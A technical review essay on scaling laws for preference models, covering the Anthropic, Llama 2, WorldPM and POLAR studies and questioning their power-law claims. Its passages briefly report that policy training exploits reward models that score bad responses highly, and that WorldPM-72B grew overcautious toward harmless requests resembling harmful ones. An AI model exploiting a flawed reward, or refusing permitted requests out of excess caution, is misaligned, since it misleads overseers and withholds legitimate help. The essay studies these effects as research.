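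Preference pretraining complicates any plot of accuracy against the number of human comparisons, because the model has already learned from about eight million other comparisons. The later WorldPM study focused on such forum votes, using fifteen million of them. The gains from model size and from data may also not be additive, since only the larger models benefited from preference pretraining when human comparisons were scarce.

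### More comparisons or a larger model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether a developer should invest in more comparisons or in larger models. They used the same seven model sizes as Askell and colleagues, and all the models had preference pretraining. Crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful response in conversations where they asked for help, and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke harmful behaviour. The main dataset contained 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons, with 5% held out for testing in the standard split.

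Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of both model size and data. The trends were more regular when the model trained on only one kind of comparison. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They do not give the base of the logarithm. If it is natural, doubling the comparisons adds 1.0 point and doubling the parameters 0.5. If it is base 10, the gains are 0.45 and 0.2. The choice matters enormously for extrapolation: a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 80% accuracy with about 17 million comparisons in one case and 17 billion in the other.

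In either base, doubling the data helps about twice as much as doubling the model size. Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling the model size helped more.

| | Stiennon and colleagues | Bai and colleagues, natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summaries | Helpfulness in conversation |
| Parameters | 160 million to 13 billion | 13 million to 52 billion |
| Comparisons | 8,000 to 64,000 | Up to about 91,000 |
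| Gain per doubling of comparisons | 1.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Gain per doubling of parameters | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |

If the logarithm is natural, the two studies found similar gains from more data but different gains from larger models. Noisier labels in the conversation data cannot explain this difference alone, because noise shrinks the measured gains from both data and size. One task may require a more capable language model than the other. Preference pretraining may also have changed the effect of model size, but it helped large models most in the earlier experiments, which would make the difference harder to explain.

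The two studies may also have measured the effect of data differently. Bai and colleagues tracked each model's accuracy during a single pass through the comparisons at a constant learning rate. Early in such a run, a model may be inaccurate partly because its parameters have not yet moved far from their starting values. That would make additional comparisons look more valuable than they are.

Model size mattered more when training weighted one kind of comparison more heavily than the other. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times their usual weight raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. A developer who needs one preference model for several purposes may therefore gain more from size than the helpfulness formula implies.

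Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 language models, about 22 times as many as in the OpenAI dataset (Touvron et al., 2023, *Llama 2*). Annotators worked in weekly batches, and the researchers held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. As the collection grew, they trained separate preference models for helpfulness and safety, in several sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate for a similar amount of data. Accuracy was still rising when the researchers had used all the data, but they did not fit a formula to these results.

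This evidence extends well beyond the range of the earlier sweeps, but the responses changed from week to week along with the quantity of data, because annotators compared responses from newer versions of the chat model as it improved. Touvron and colleagues warn that a preference model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses from a new version if its training data include none of them. The test set was drawn from every week, so a preference model trained on more weeks of data had also seen more of the response types in it. Some of the improvement may come from this better match.

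Meta's final models were also less accurate than the Anthropic formula might lead one to expect. The helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, against roughly 72% at Anthropic. The test sets differ in difficulty, however. Bai and colleagues excluded comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, whereas Meta kept them and reported accuracy separately for each strength of preference:

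| Annotator's judgment of the chosen response | Accuracy of the helpfulness model |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

The same preference model could thus score from 55% to 81%, depending on which pairs the test set contains. The gain per doubling probably also depends on the mix of pairs, because even a perfect model would score only slightly above chance on pairs where annotators are nearly guessing.

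### Whether these trends imply a power law

None of these accuracy trends establishes a power law in the loss. Stiennon and colleagues varied the data by a factor of eight, too narrow a range to tell a power law from a logarithmic trend. Random variation between training runs also adds uncertainty. The order of the data and the initial values of the scoring layer affected their results, so they trained with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best model.

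The sweeps over size cover a much wider range, a factor of 4,000 at Anthropic, so a bend in the curve should be easier to see. But measurement error is still large compared with the effect. A test set of about 4,800 held-out helpfulness comparisons gives a standard error of roughly 0.65 points in one model's accuracy, while the formula predicts a gain of only 0.5 points from doubling the parameters. Some of the error cancels when models are compared on the same test set.

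The straight line clearly failed on OpenAI's summarisation comparisons. Bai and colleagues trained their models on this dataset and found a fairly sharp change in behaviour between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. They wondered whether this was because a model with about 6 billion parameters had generated the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had reported a steady gain of 1.8 points per doubling of model size on the same dataset. Both results may be right, since the two groups used different language models, but an average gain per doubling can also hide a jump.

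Askell and colleagues plotted the loss itself against model size, which gives more direct evidence. Larger models had a lower loss on every fine-tuning dataset. The loss followed a power law fairly closely on some datasets, but it often deviated by a large amount, and on some datasets it began to fall faster at around a hundred million parameters. Calibration may explain part of this, since every model except the smallest was very well calibrated on the summarisation data.

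The losses from preference pretraining followed a clearer trend, but the 52-billion-parameter model departed from it. Askell and colleagues offered three possible reasons: too few comparisons for a model of that size, a limit set by unpredictable votes and edits, or badly chosen training settings. In the two-variable scaling law, the data term would dominate in the first case, and the loss would be near the floor E in the second. More comparisons would help only in the first of these two cases, and a sweep over model size alone cannot distinguish them.

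Most of these measurements also use test comparisons from the same source as the training data. A developer who uses the preference model to improve a policy will soon need it to judge better responses than those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses had high scores. Such pairs are rarer in the training data, and their scores lie closer together. They also tested their largest preference model on comparisons written by Anthropic researchers, where it reached 86% accuracy. It made a few very confident mistakes, in which it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

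More recent results, which don't repeat these experiments, are mixed. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on generative reward models that reason before judging, notes that some published scalar models with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperform models with 20 or 27 billion from the same series. Published models can also differ in their training data and starting language model, so this shows only that other choices can outweigh the advantage of size. The paper's own reasoning models, built on one family of language models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, did improve with size across three benchmarks. It calls this a scaling law, but the evidence is a straight line through three points.

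*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies the amount of data much more widely, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. But its labels come from a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people.

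## The WorldPM study of fifteen million forum votes

The largest human-labelled sweep had only 1.4 million comparisons, whereas votes on public forums are free and far more numerous. Askell and colleagues had trained preference models on such votes before fine-tuning, but had said little about how the results change with the number of votes. *WorldPM* (World Preference Modeling; Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, studied that question using about 15 million pairs of forum replies and language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

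The WorldPM paper claims that preference models follow scaling laws similar to those of language models. Its results support this claim most strongly for recognising wrong or flawed answers, and hardly at all for predicting which of two acceptable answers people will prefer.

### Turning votes into comparisons

Wang and colleagues made each pair by randomly drawing two replies to the same post that had different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). The reply with more net votes became the chosen response. On Stack Exchange, where the questioner can also accept a reply, they counted acceptance as one extra upvote. In one training pair, a beginner asks where a front-end web developer can find freelance work. The chosen reply, with 11 votes, warns that the work usually also requires some server-side knowledge. The rejected reply, with 8 votes, recommends building a portfolio by designing pages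 for friends and voluntary organisations.

Nobody had to choose between those two replies, and a difference of three votes could easily be chance, but narrow margins mattered little. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with margins of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes, and tested them on choices made by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. Accuracy was between 62.3% and 63.1% for every margin. The model trained on the narrowest margins scored about 5 points lower on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, but it had the best result on another benchmark.

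The choice of forum mattered more. WorldPM trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and another on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone.

| Training source | Chatbot Arena users' choices | Correct against incorrect answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
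| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Models trained on Stack Exchange votes did best on every benchmark, so the large runs used only those votes. Some of the same benchmarks reappear in the scaling tests, so those tests are not fully independent of the decision to use Stack Exchange. Training on the mathematics board alone worked about as well as training on the whole site, even for general conversation, and Wang and colleagues infer that people's preferences transfer across topics.

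They also tried to remove noise by scoring the pairs with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model and discarding those where its scores contradicted the votes. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4%. The Stack Exchange model improved by 2 points at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and by 1 point or less on the other benchmarks. Models trained only on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs tended to score the worse response higher on every benchmark, and picked the correct answer 35% to 36% of the time.

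Wang and colleagues conclude that the discarded votes express genuine but opposing preferences, and that filtering only imposes the reward model's preferences. They therefore left the votes unfiltered. Their argument works for matters of taste, but the correct answers in these tests come from reference solutions and automatic checks. A model that scores the incorrect answer higher almost two times in three is therefore making errors, and some of the discarded votes probably do mislead a preference model about correctness.

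Most questions had only one reply and many replies had no votes, so much of the site could not supply pairs. The rest yielded 15 million pairs, containing roughly 30 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on each pair once, in batches of about 10,000, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They do not mention also training the models to predict the better reply's text, which Askell and colleagues had found necessary for preference pretraining. The models still helped with later fine-tuning, so this second objective may not be necessary for larger models and datasets.

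### Three patterns on twelve test sets

Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley–Terry loss throughout training on twelve test sets, none of which contain comparisons from Stack Exchange. They sorted the sets into three categories.

| Category | Test sets | Loss as the number of votes grows |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: the worse response looks good | RM-Bench chat (inserted factual errors), OffsetBias (well-written but wrong or off-topic), LLMBar (subtly flawed) | Falls at all three model sizes |
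| Objective: one response is verifiably correct | MBPP-Plus and HumanEvalPack (programming), MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA (academic knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) | Falls on all six only for the 72-billion-parameter model |
| Subjective: somebody's judgment decides | Chatbot Arena (users), HelpSteer2 (trained annotators), RMB helpfulness (GPT-4 with human checks) | Soon levels off, or rises |

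The adversarial results matter because policy training favours any response that scores well, even if it is bad. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models give bad responses high scores because they have seen too little data. The steady improvement with more data, even at 1.5 billion parameters, supports that explanation.

The smallest model failed to generalise on any of the six objective tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on MBPP-Plus and IFEval, but its loss rose on GPQA and HumanEvalPack. A rising loss does not necessarily mean that the ranking got worse, because overconfidence alone can raise the loss of a model that is close to guessing. Models of this size were close to guessing on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Even after fine-tuning on labelled comparisons, they told correct answers from incorrect ones with only 55% to 58% accuracy.

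Wang and colleagues call the objective pattern emergent, meaning that the ability appears only in large models. They tested no models between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so the change could be gradual or abrupt. They chose a learning rate and batch size by comparing settings on the 7-billion-parameter model, then used the same values for every model. The other two might have done better with different settings.

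Safety tests, which appear only in an appendix, don't fit the three patterns. As votes were added, the loss on RMB's harmlessness comparisons fell for the smallest model, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest, which had benefited most from additional votes on other tests. The 72-billion-parameter model could still recognise harmful content but became more cautious about harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about weapons in a video game. Wang and colleagues speculate that some of this caution is reasonable, because an answer about a game might also apply to real weapons.

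WorldPM also reports that the training loss dropped sharply about 12.6 million pairs into the largest run. At the same time, the gradients, which set the direction and size of each parameter update, spiked and then subsided. The paper calls this a moment of epiphany, in which the model found a more general representation of preferences. This is a conjecture about a single run, and an unstable training step or a change in the mix of pairs might also explain the drop. A second run with the pairs in a different order would help to tell these explanations apart. In a later experiment, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from 5 million pairs already gave substantial gains after fine-tuning, so those gains did not depend on the later drop in loss.

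### Whether the losses follow a power law

Wang and colleagues describe the falling losses as power laws, but they give no exponent, floor or fit error for any curve, in the main text or the appendices. Readers therefore cannot use the results to predict the loss of a larger run or check whether a logarithmic trend would fit as well. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), which covers a method that needs no preference labels, does give a fitted curve for model size, which explains 98.9% of the variation in loss.

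The evidence on model size comes from three points, at 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The formula E + A/N^α has three unknowns, so it can exactly fit any three losses in which each doubling of size helps less than the one before. Three points therefore cannot test it.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, gives results for the intermediate sizes, though with a different measurement. Its preference models were built on the Qwen2.5 series and trained on 82,000 comparisons, without forum votes. Their RewardBench accuracy was 92.0% at 7 billion parameters, 93.2% at 14 billion, 93.6% at 32 billion and 95.2% at 72 billion. The report presents this as confirmation of the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. Accuracy rose with each increase in size, by an average of about 0.9 points per doubling, but accuracy on one benchmark doesn't show the form of the loss curve.

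The evidence on data is better, because each of the three runs produced a whole curve. But the learning rate rose over the first tenth of training, about 1.5 million pairs, and was constant only after that. The useful part of each curve, where the training procedure was uniform, therefore covers only a tenfold increase in data, from about 1.5 million to 15 million pairs. That is too little to distinguish a power law from a logarithmic trend.

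Wang and colleagues use both descriptions. They say that the test losses follow a power law, but that the training loss decreases logarithmically and one of their accuracy measures grows logarithmically. When they discuss fine-tuning, they say that scaling laws predict that linear gains require exponentially more data, which is a logarithmic trend.

Wang and colleagues' description of the training loss deserves the most weight. The model sees each pair only once, so its loss on each new batch is in effect a loss on held-out data from the training source. This is the closest equivalent in the study to what Kaplan and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues call the curve logarithmic, though they may be using the term loosely, since a loss cannot fall logarithmically forever.

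Even a well-fitted power law on the twelve test sets would mean something different from one in language modelling. In an objective test, a checker or reference answer establishes which response is correct, so label noise is close to zero. If the loss levelled off on such a test, the cause would be something missing from the votes or something the model is too small to learn. A floor estimated from HelpSteer2 would also include disagreement between annotators.

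### Style and the flat subjective results

Wang and colleagues suspected that the subjective tests showed no improvement because the people and models who labelled them favour a certain style. They measured style with four features: a response's length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each test pair they combined the difference in scores, D, with the differences in style, Z:

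R = α·D + β·Z

They then chose α and β to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on the test set, with R in place of the score difference. This is a logistic regression with the preference model's output as one predictor and style as the others. For comparison, they repeated it without style by setting β = 0. If the loss is much lower with style included, the labels depend on style in ways the model's scores do not reflect. The coefficient α also corrects any uniform error in the scale of the scores, so overconfidence alone cannot explain the remaining loss.

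Including style made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed guidelines and whose designers checked for consensus. It made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and that difference grew with more votes and larger models. With style included, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on the human labels but still slightly worse on the GPT-4 labels.

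This widening makes sense if the preference models came to favour longer replies less while the labellers still favoured them. To test this, Wang and colleagues measured how closely the models' choices on held-out forum pairs matched the longer reply, using a correlation coefficient for yes-or-no variables. The correlation fell as data and model size grew. Forum voters also favour longer replies, but less strongly than the models did, so the models at first relied on length too much.

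The WorldPM study then split the held-out forum pairs by length. Where voters had chosen the longer reply, accuracy was already 82% very early in training and stayed about there. Where voters had chosen the shorter reply, accuracy started at 57% and rose throughout. Early on, the model had learned a simple rule that works for most pairs, which is to favor the longer reply. Later training mostly improved accuracy on the pairs where this rule fails, which require the model to learn something about content.

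A practical test gave similar results. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 responses to each prompt and used preference models from different stages of training to pick the best. The chosen responses grew shorter as training went on. AI judges then assessed them on Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. Arena Hard judges are told to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, and results kept improving until about 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval judges are asked only which output is best from a human perspective, and the scores closely followed length. The 72-billion-parameter model reached its best AlpacaEval result after 0.6 million pairs. How long scaling appears to help on a subjective task therefore depends partly on the judge's instructions.

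Labelling mistakes can also hide progress. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, the question was whether a + c must divide b + d if a divides b and c divides d. The user preferred a response with a false proof to one with a valid counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13). WorldPM scored the false proof at −1.84 and the counterexample at 0.76. This gave the user's choice a probability of 7%, for a loss of 2.67, nearly four times the loss from guessing. A model that favoured the correct answer more strongly would have an even higher loss on this pair. Wang and colleagues show only three questionable comparisons from Chatbot Arena and do not estimate how common they are.

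Style cannot be the full explanation, because the style correction barely affected HelpSteer2, and its loss still did not fall with more votes. Even after accounting for style, Wang and colleagues leave open why more training does not improve results on any of the three subjective test sets. They suspect that what forum voters value conflicts with what the labellers value in other ways too. Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the description published with the trained model, gives a more general version of this explanation, in which a subjective judgment averages over many qualities and gains on some cancel losses on others. HelpSteer2 offers some support, because its annotators also rated complexity and verbosity, and the loss on those ratings rose as the models lost their preference for length. But this explanation is hard to refute until someone identifies the other qualities and measures them separately.

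Label noise is another possible explanation, but the study's results on Chatbot Arena are evidence against it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs agreed with 62.8% of the users' choices, while one trained on 800,000 pairs from existing preference datasets agreed with 65.5%. Training on 2 million Stack Exchange pairs raised agreement to only 63.1%. The Chatbot Arena labels therefore contain something that a preference model can learn, but it learns this less well from forum votes.

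### What forum votes add before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tested WorldPM as a starting point for fine-tuning on three datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons), UltraFeedback (about 100,000), and a collection from the RLHFlow project (about 800,000). On each dataset, they fine-tuned one model that had been trained on forum votes and one that had not.

They report gains of more than 5% on many tests and more than 10% on some, but these percentages are relative to the starting accuracy. On RM-Bench's programming comparisons, for example, forum votes raised the accuracy of the largest model from 60.75% to 69.30% after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2. That appears as a gain of 14.08%, though it is 8.55 percentage points. Averaging their style-controlled results over eight objective and three adversarial tests gives these changes in percentage points:

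| Labelled comparisons | Objective, 7B | Objective, 72B | Adversarial, 7B | Adversarial, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | +2.6 | +5.2 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | +2.1 | +3.3 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| 800,000 (RLHFlow) | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.3 | −0.4 |

The benefit of forum votes shrinks as the labelled dataset grows, and it shrinks faster for the larger model. With 7,000 labelled comparisons, forum votes improved the 72-billion-parameter model on 17 of 18 reward-model tests, including the safety tests. With 800,000, they improved it on 11 and made it worse on 7. The datasets also differ in quality and content, so size may not be the only reason. Wang and colleagues mention both the scale and the quality of the RLHFlow data to explain an exception to the general improvement.

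Before any fine-tuning, WorldPM was right on about 90% of the comparisons in two adversarial tests, RM-Bench chat and OffsetBias. Fine-tuning on labelled data lowered the largest model's accuracy on RM-Bench chat to between 79% and 85%. The model partly lost what it had learned about well-disguised errors when it trained on comparisons that emphasise other things.

Correcting for style also understates the practical benefit of the forum votes. After fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.8% on OffsetBias without earlier training on the votes and 82.4% with it. With the style correction, the scores were 78.9% and 86.6%. More than half of the raw gain therefore came from a weaker reliance on style. A developer who trains a policy on the model's uncorrected scores still gets that part of the benefit.

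Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model from checkpoints at 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. Training on more pairs before fine-tuning generally helped. Accuracy on objective tests rose most consistently, while subjective results fluctuated.

*Nemotron-Cascade* reported a less favourable independent test, which fine-tuned WorldPM and the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the same 82,000 comparisons. WorldPM led early in training, but the ordinary model caught up and finished ahead on RewardBench, 95.2% to 94.1%. Most of the gap came from the benchmark's difficult chat comparisons, where the ordinary model scored 89.7% and WorldPM 86.4%. Wang and colleagues had seen a smaller decline in the same category with UltraFeedback, a dataset of similar size.

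A difference of one percentage point on RewardBench is weak evidence about preference models in general, because the benchmark leaves strong models little room to improve. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that existing reward models score about 20 points lower on the benchmark's successor. Still, the result contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that forum votes help universally. An early lead that later disappears fits their finding that the advantage is greatest when labelled data are scarce.

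### Results from policy training

Wang and colleagues also used WorldPM to train a policy. They fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter preference models on Alibaba's in-house comparisons, one starting from WorldPM and the other not. They then used each preference model's scores to train the language model QwQ-32B with group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that draws several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

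| Benchmark | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (in-house) | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Programming (in-house) | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| Open questions (in-house) | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| Creative writing (in-house) | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Following instructions (in-house) | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| MT-Bench | 8.56 | 8.62 |

All eight results improved. The gains of 4% to 8% that Wang and colleagues emphasise are differences in points and cover only programming, creative writing and instruction following. Mathematics and open questions gained 2.3 and 1.1 points. The comparison uses only one training run with each preference model, and outsiders cannot repeat it without the in-house data.

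The improvement in creative writing is surprising given the flat subjective results. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on in-house comparisons taught the model the stylistic preferences it lacked, while the forum votes improved its judgment of content. Another is that the judge shares some of WorldPM's preferences, since the in-house benchmarks follow the method of Arena Hard, whose instructions favour conciseness. Human evaluation of the two policies would help distinguish these explanations.

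Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training on the votes helps most in the areas where developers least need a preference model. Programs can now check many answers in mathematics and coding, and retrieval systems can help to check facts, but preference models remain indispensable for judging subjective qualities. They conclude that progress on those qualities depends more on better annotation strategies, and on methods that capture more than surface preferences, than on additional pretraining data. They want to reduce the influence of a small number of annotators, and argue that models should learn from people's natural choices instead of deliberate labels. The second recommendation is harder to reconcile with their results, because the forum votes were already natural choices.

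The WorldPM paper also lists limitations. Its dataset of thirty billion tokens is small compared with the trillions used in ordinary pretraining, and other forums could supply more. Its analysis of style covers length and formatting but not emotional tone or cultural preferences, so it does not show how much those contribute to the flat results.

The fine-tuning results support their emphasis on annotation. Without forum votes, replacing the 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons with RLHFlow's 800,000 raised the largest model's style-controlled accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices from 64.8% to 68.1%. Adding 15 million forum votes raised accuracy by 1.9 points with the smaller labelled set and by 0.8 points with the larger.

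## Scaling on comparisons that nobody labelled

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University try to do most of the training without any human judgment, not even forum votes. Their method, POLAR (policy discriminative learning), trains a preference model to recognise whether the same language model wrote two responses. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the researchers already know which model wrote each response. They also publish fitted exponents, which the WorldPM study does not.

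### How POLAR makes its comparisons

A program produces each pre-training example in four steps:

1. It takes a piece of ordinary text and keeps only the opening, between 1 and 1,024 tokens. This is the prompt, p.
2. It picks two language models at random from a pool of 184.
3. The first model writes two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the second model writes one, B₁.
4. The preference model reads the prompt with A₁ as a reference and gives scores to A₂ and B₁.

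Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁))

where r(p, reference, candidate) is the score. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that each score also depends on a reference, and the "chosen" response is the one by the reference's author. If the second model is the better writer, training still pushes its continuation down. About 99% of the 3.6 trillion tokens in the full dataset come from continuing ordinary text, and the rest from answering instructions.

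With a large pool, the score that minimises this loss is the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant. The numerator is the candidate's probability if the reference's author wrote it, and the denominator is its probability if another model in the pool did. A continuation three times as probable from that author as from the others should score log 3, or about 1.1, higher than one equally probable from both. Some pairs will always be hard, because 78 models in the pool are successive versions of a single model and presumably write alike. This similarity sets a floor on the loss, as disagreement among annotators does with human labels.

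A second stage teaches the model what people want. Company staff ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts, from best (A) to worst (C), and the model trained on

loss = −log σ(r(p, A, B) − r(p, A, C))

The best response serves only as the reference and never receives a score. The finished model still needs a reference whenever it scores anything.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the reference affects the score. The question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a one-sentence answer of 3, which is correct. A candidate identical to the reference scores 0.69. A candidate that spells out the word, counts correctly and answers 3 scores −6.48, and a one-sentence answer of 2 scores −9.52. The score gap between the two correct answers is larger than the gap between the longer correct answer and the wrong one. In another example, however,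 a near-copy of the reference with factual errors scores below an accurate summary in quite different words, so the model does more than match wording.

### The case against absolute preferences

Dou and colleagues object to what they call absolute preference modelling, which scores responses against a fixed standard. They argue that annotators' standards differ, labels are expensive, and the resulting models often do badly on unfamiliar data. In *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, the slides for a conference talk on the same work, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) add that the annotation has to cover every stage of the policy's training.

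The POLAR paper also argues more generally that any criterion for ranking responses has an opposite that reverses the ranking. Nobody can list all the criteria, so the paper proposes a first stage of training that favours none of them. It starts from the formula behind DPO, which expresses a response's score in terms of the ratio between its probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the starting policy. A score can therefore describe how to move from the current policy to a target policy without specifying what makes the target good. POLAR uses the reference response to represent the target policy.

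That formula leads to the pre-training loss only by analogy. Pre-training compares randomly chosen models, none of which is known to be optimal for anything, and it uses the other models in the pool in place of the starting policy.

The argument about opposite criteria is also weaker than it seems. Few people prefer false answers to true ones, and WorldPM's forum votes did help with tasks that the voters never saw. Askell and colleagues' experiment with shuffled symbols gives the argument some support, since learning a badly wrong order first was worse than learning no order. But POLAR only postpones the choice of a standard. The staff's rankings supply one in the second stage, and whoever picks the reference supplies one again at every use.

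POLAR is more flexible than a conventional preference model, which ranks the responses to a given prompt in one fixed order. POLAR's ranking can change with the reference, so in principle a developer who wants short answers can provide a short reference without retraining the model.

### What the scaling fits measure

For the scaling experiments, the researchers trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. They measured the loss on held-out examples of the pre-training task.

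| Resource | Fitted loss | R² | Cut in loss from doubling | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 0.9 · N^(−0.0425) | 0.989 | 2.9% | 9.3% |
| Training compute, C | 2.4 · C^(−0.0342) | 0.991 | 2.3% | 7.6% |

R² is the share of the variation in loss that the curve accounts for. If N counts individual parameters, the first formula gives a loss of 0.42 for the smallest model and 0.37 for the largest, compared with 0.693 for guessing. By the same formula, halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters.

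The high R² values are weaker evidence for a power law than they look. The models span only a factor of 20 in size, and over that range a logarithmic trend through the same endpoints would differ from the fitted power law by less than 0.001. An R² of 0.989 leaves typical errors of roughly 0.002, so the five points are not enough to tell the two trends apart.

The formulas also have no floor on the loss, so they predict that a big enough model could identify the author almost perfectly. That is implausible when some of the authors are so alike. If the true floor were 0.30, an apparent exponent of 0.0425 near a loss of 0.40 would correspond to a real exponent of 0.17 for the loss above the floor.

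Neither fit includes the two models that the team released, which have 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their losses could have tested the fits on larger runs. The parameter formula predicts a loss of 0.36 for the smaller model and 0.34 for the larger, but the paper plots their training curves without comparing them with a prediction. The comparison would have been imperfect because the released models also trained on far more data (0.94 trillion tokens for the smaller and 3.6 trillion for the larger).

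Dou and colleagues also did not fit a curve for the number of comparisons. They varied size and compute across the five models and assumed that each had enough data, so their results do not show how much a developer would gain from ten times as many unlabelled pairs. They expect data preparation to cost considerably more than for an ordinary language model, because other language models have to write all of the data. Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter model took 175 hours on 912 GPUs.

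### Whether preference accuracy follows

A lower loss on this task means that a model is better at recognising authorship, but whether it also becomes better at predicting preferences must be measured separately. The main test was *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which 14 language models responded to real users' prompts and GPT-4 scored the responses. For each prompt, POLAR received the top-ranked response as its reference and had to score the second-ranked response above the third. The researchers also tested it on user queries for which people had ranked the responses.

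After learning to recognise authors, but before the second stage, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted preferences correctly 66.3% of the time. This was barely better than the 65.5% achieved by a standard, general-purpose measure of textual similarity to the reference, computed from OpenAI's embeddings. Fine-tuning on the staff's rankings raised the model's accuracy to 74.0%.

The researchers also trained versions without the pre-training stage, and versions with neither pre-training nor references. All versions used the same human rankings. The last two columns below show an 8-billion-parameter policy's average score on 20 benchmarks after reinforcement learning with each preference model. The policy's average was 56.5 before reinforcement learning.

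| Version | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy average, 1.8B | Policy average, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and reference | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Reference only | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Neither | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.6 | 59.7 |

Pre-training on 3.6 trillion tokens added 1.4 points of preference accuracy to the smaller model and nothing to the larger one. The larger model was more accurate both with and without pre-training, but its lead was wider without it. On this test, then, the scaling law for authorship does not hold for preferences.

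The benefit of pre-training is clearer in policy training than on standard preference tests. Pre-training raised the policy's average by 3.1 points with the smaller preference model and 2.4 with the larger, more than the reference did in either case. Dou and colleagues conclude that these tests miss part of what a preference model can do. They also describe the 7-billion-parameter model's advantage in policy training as a significant scaling effect. That advantage ranged from about half a point for two policies to 3.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and the larger preference model had also trained on nearly four times as much data. For the policy in the table, the preference model's size made less difference with pre-training than without it.

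### The lead over WorldPM-72B

In the paper's best-known result, POLAR-7B beat the version of WorldPM-72B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback by an average of 5.8 percentage points in preference accuracy, with a tenth of the parameters. However, POLAR's input included the best response to every prompt.

To address this, the researchers tested every rival both with and without the reference in the prompt and reported the better result. But these models had never been trained with references, and adding one mostly lowered their accuracy. The average fell from 72.4% to 70.6% for Skywork-Reward-27B and from 66.7% to 64.5% for InternLM2-Reward-20B. The comparison is therefore still uneven, because a model gains little from a reference it has not learned to use.

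The versions without pre-training are a better control. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, adding a reference to otherwise conventional training raised accuracy from 70.8% to 76.5%. Pre-training did not contribute to this 5.7-point gain, which is as large as the whole lead over WorldPM.

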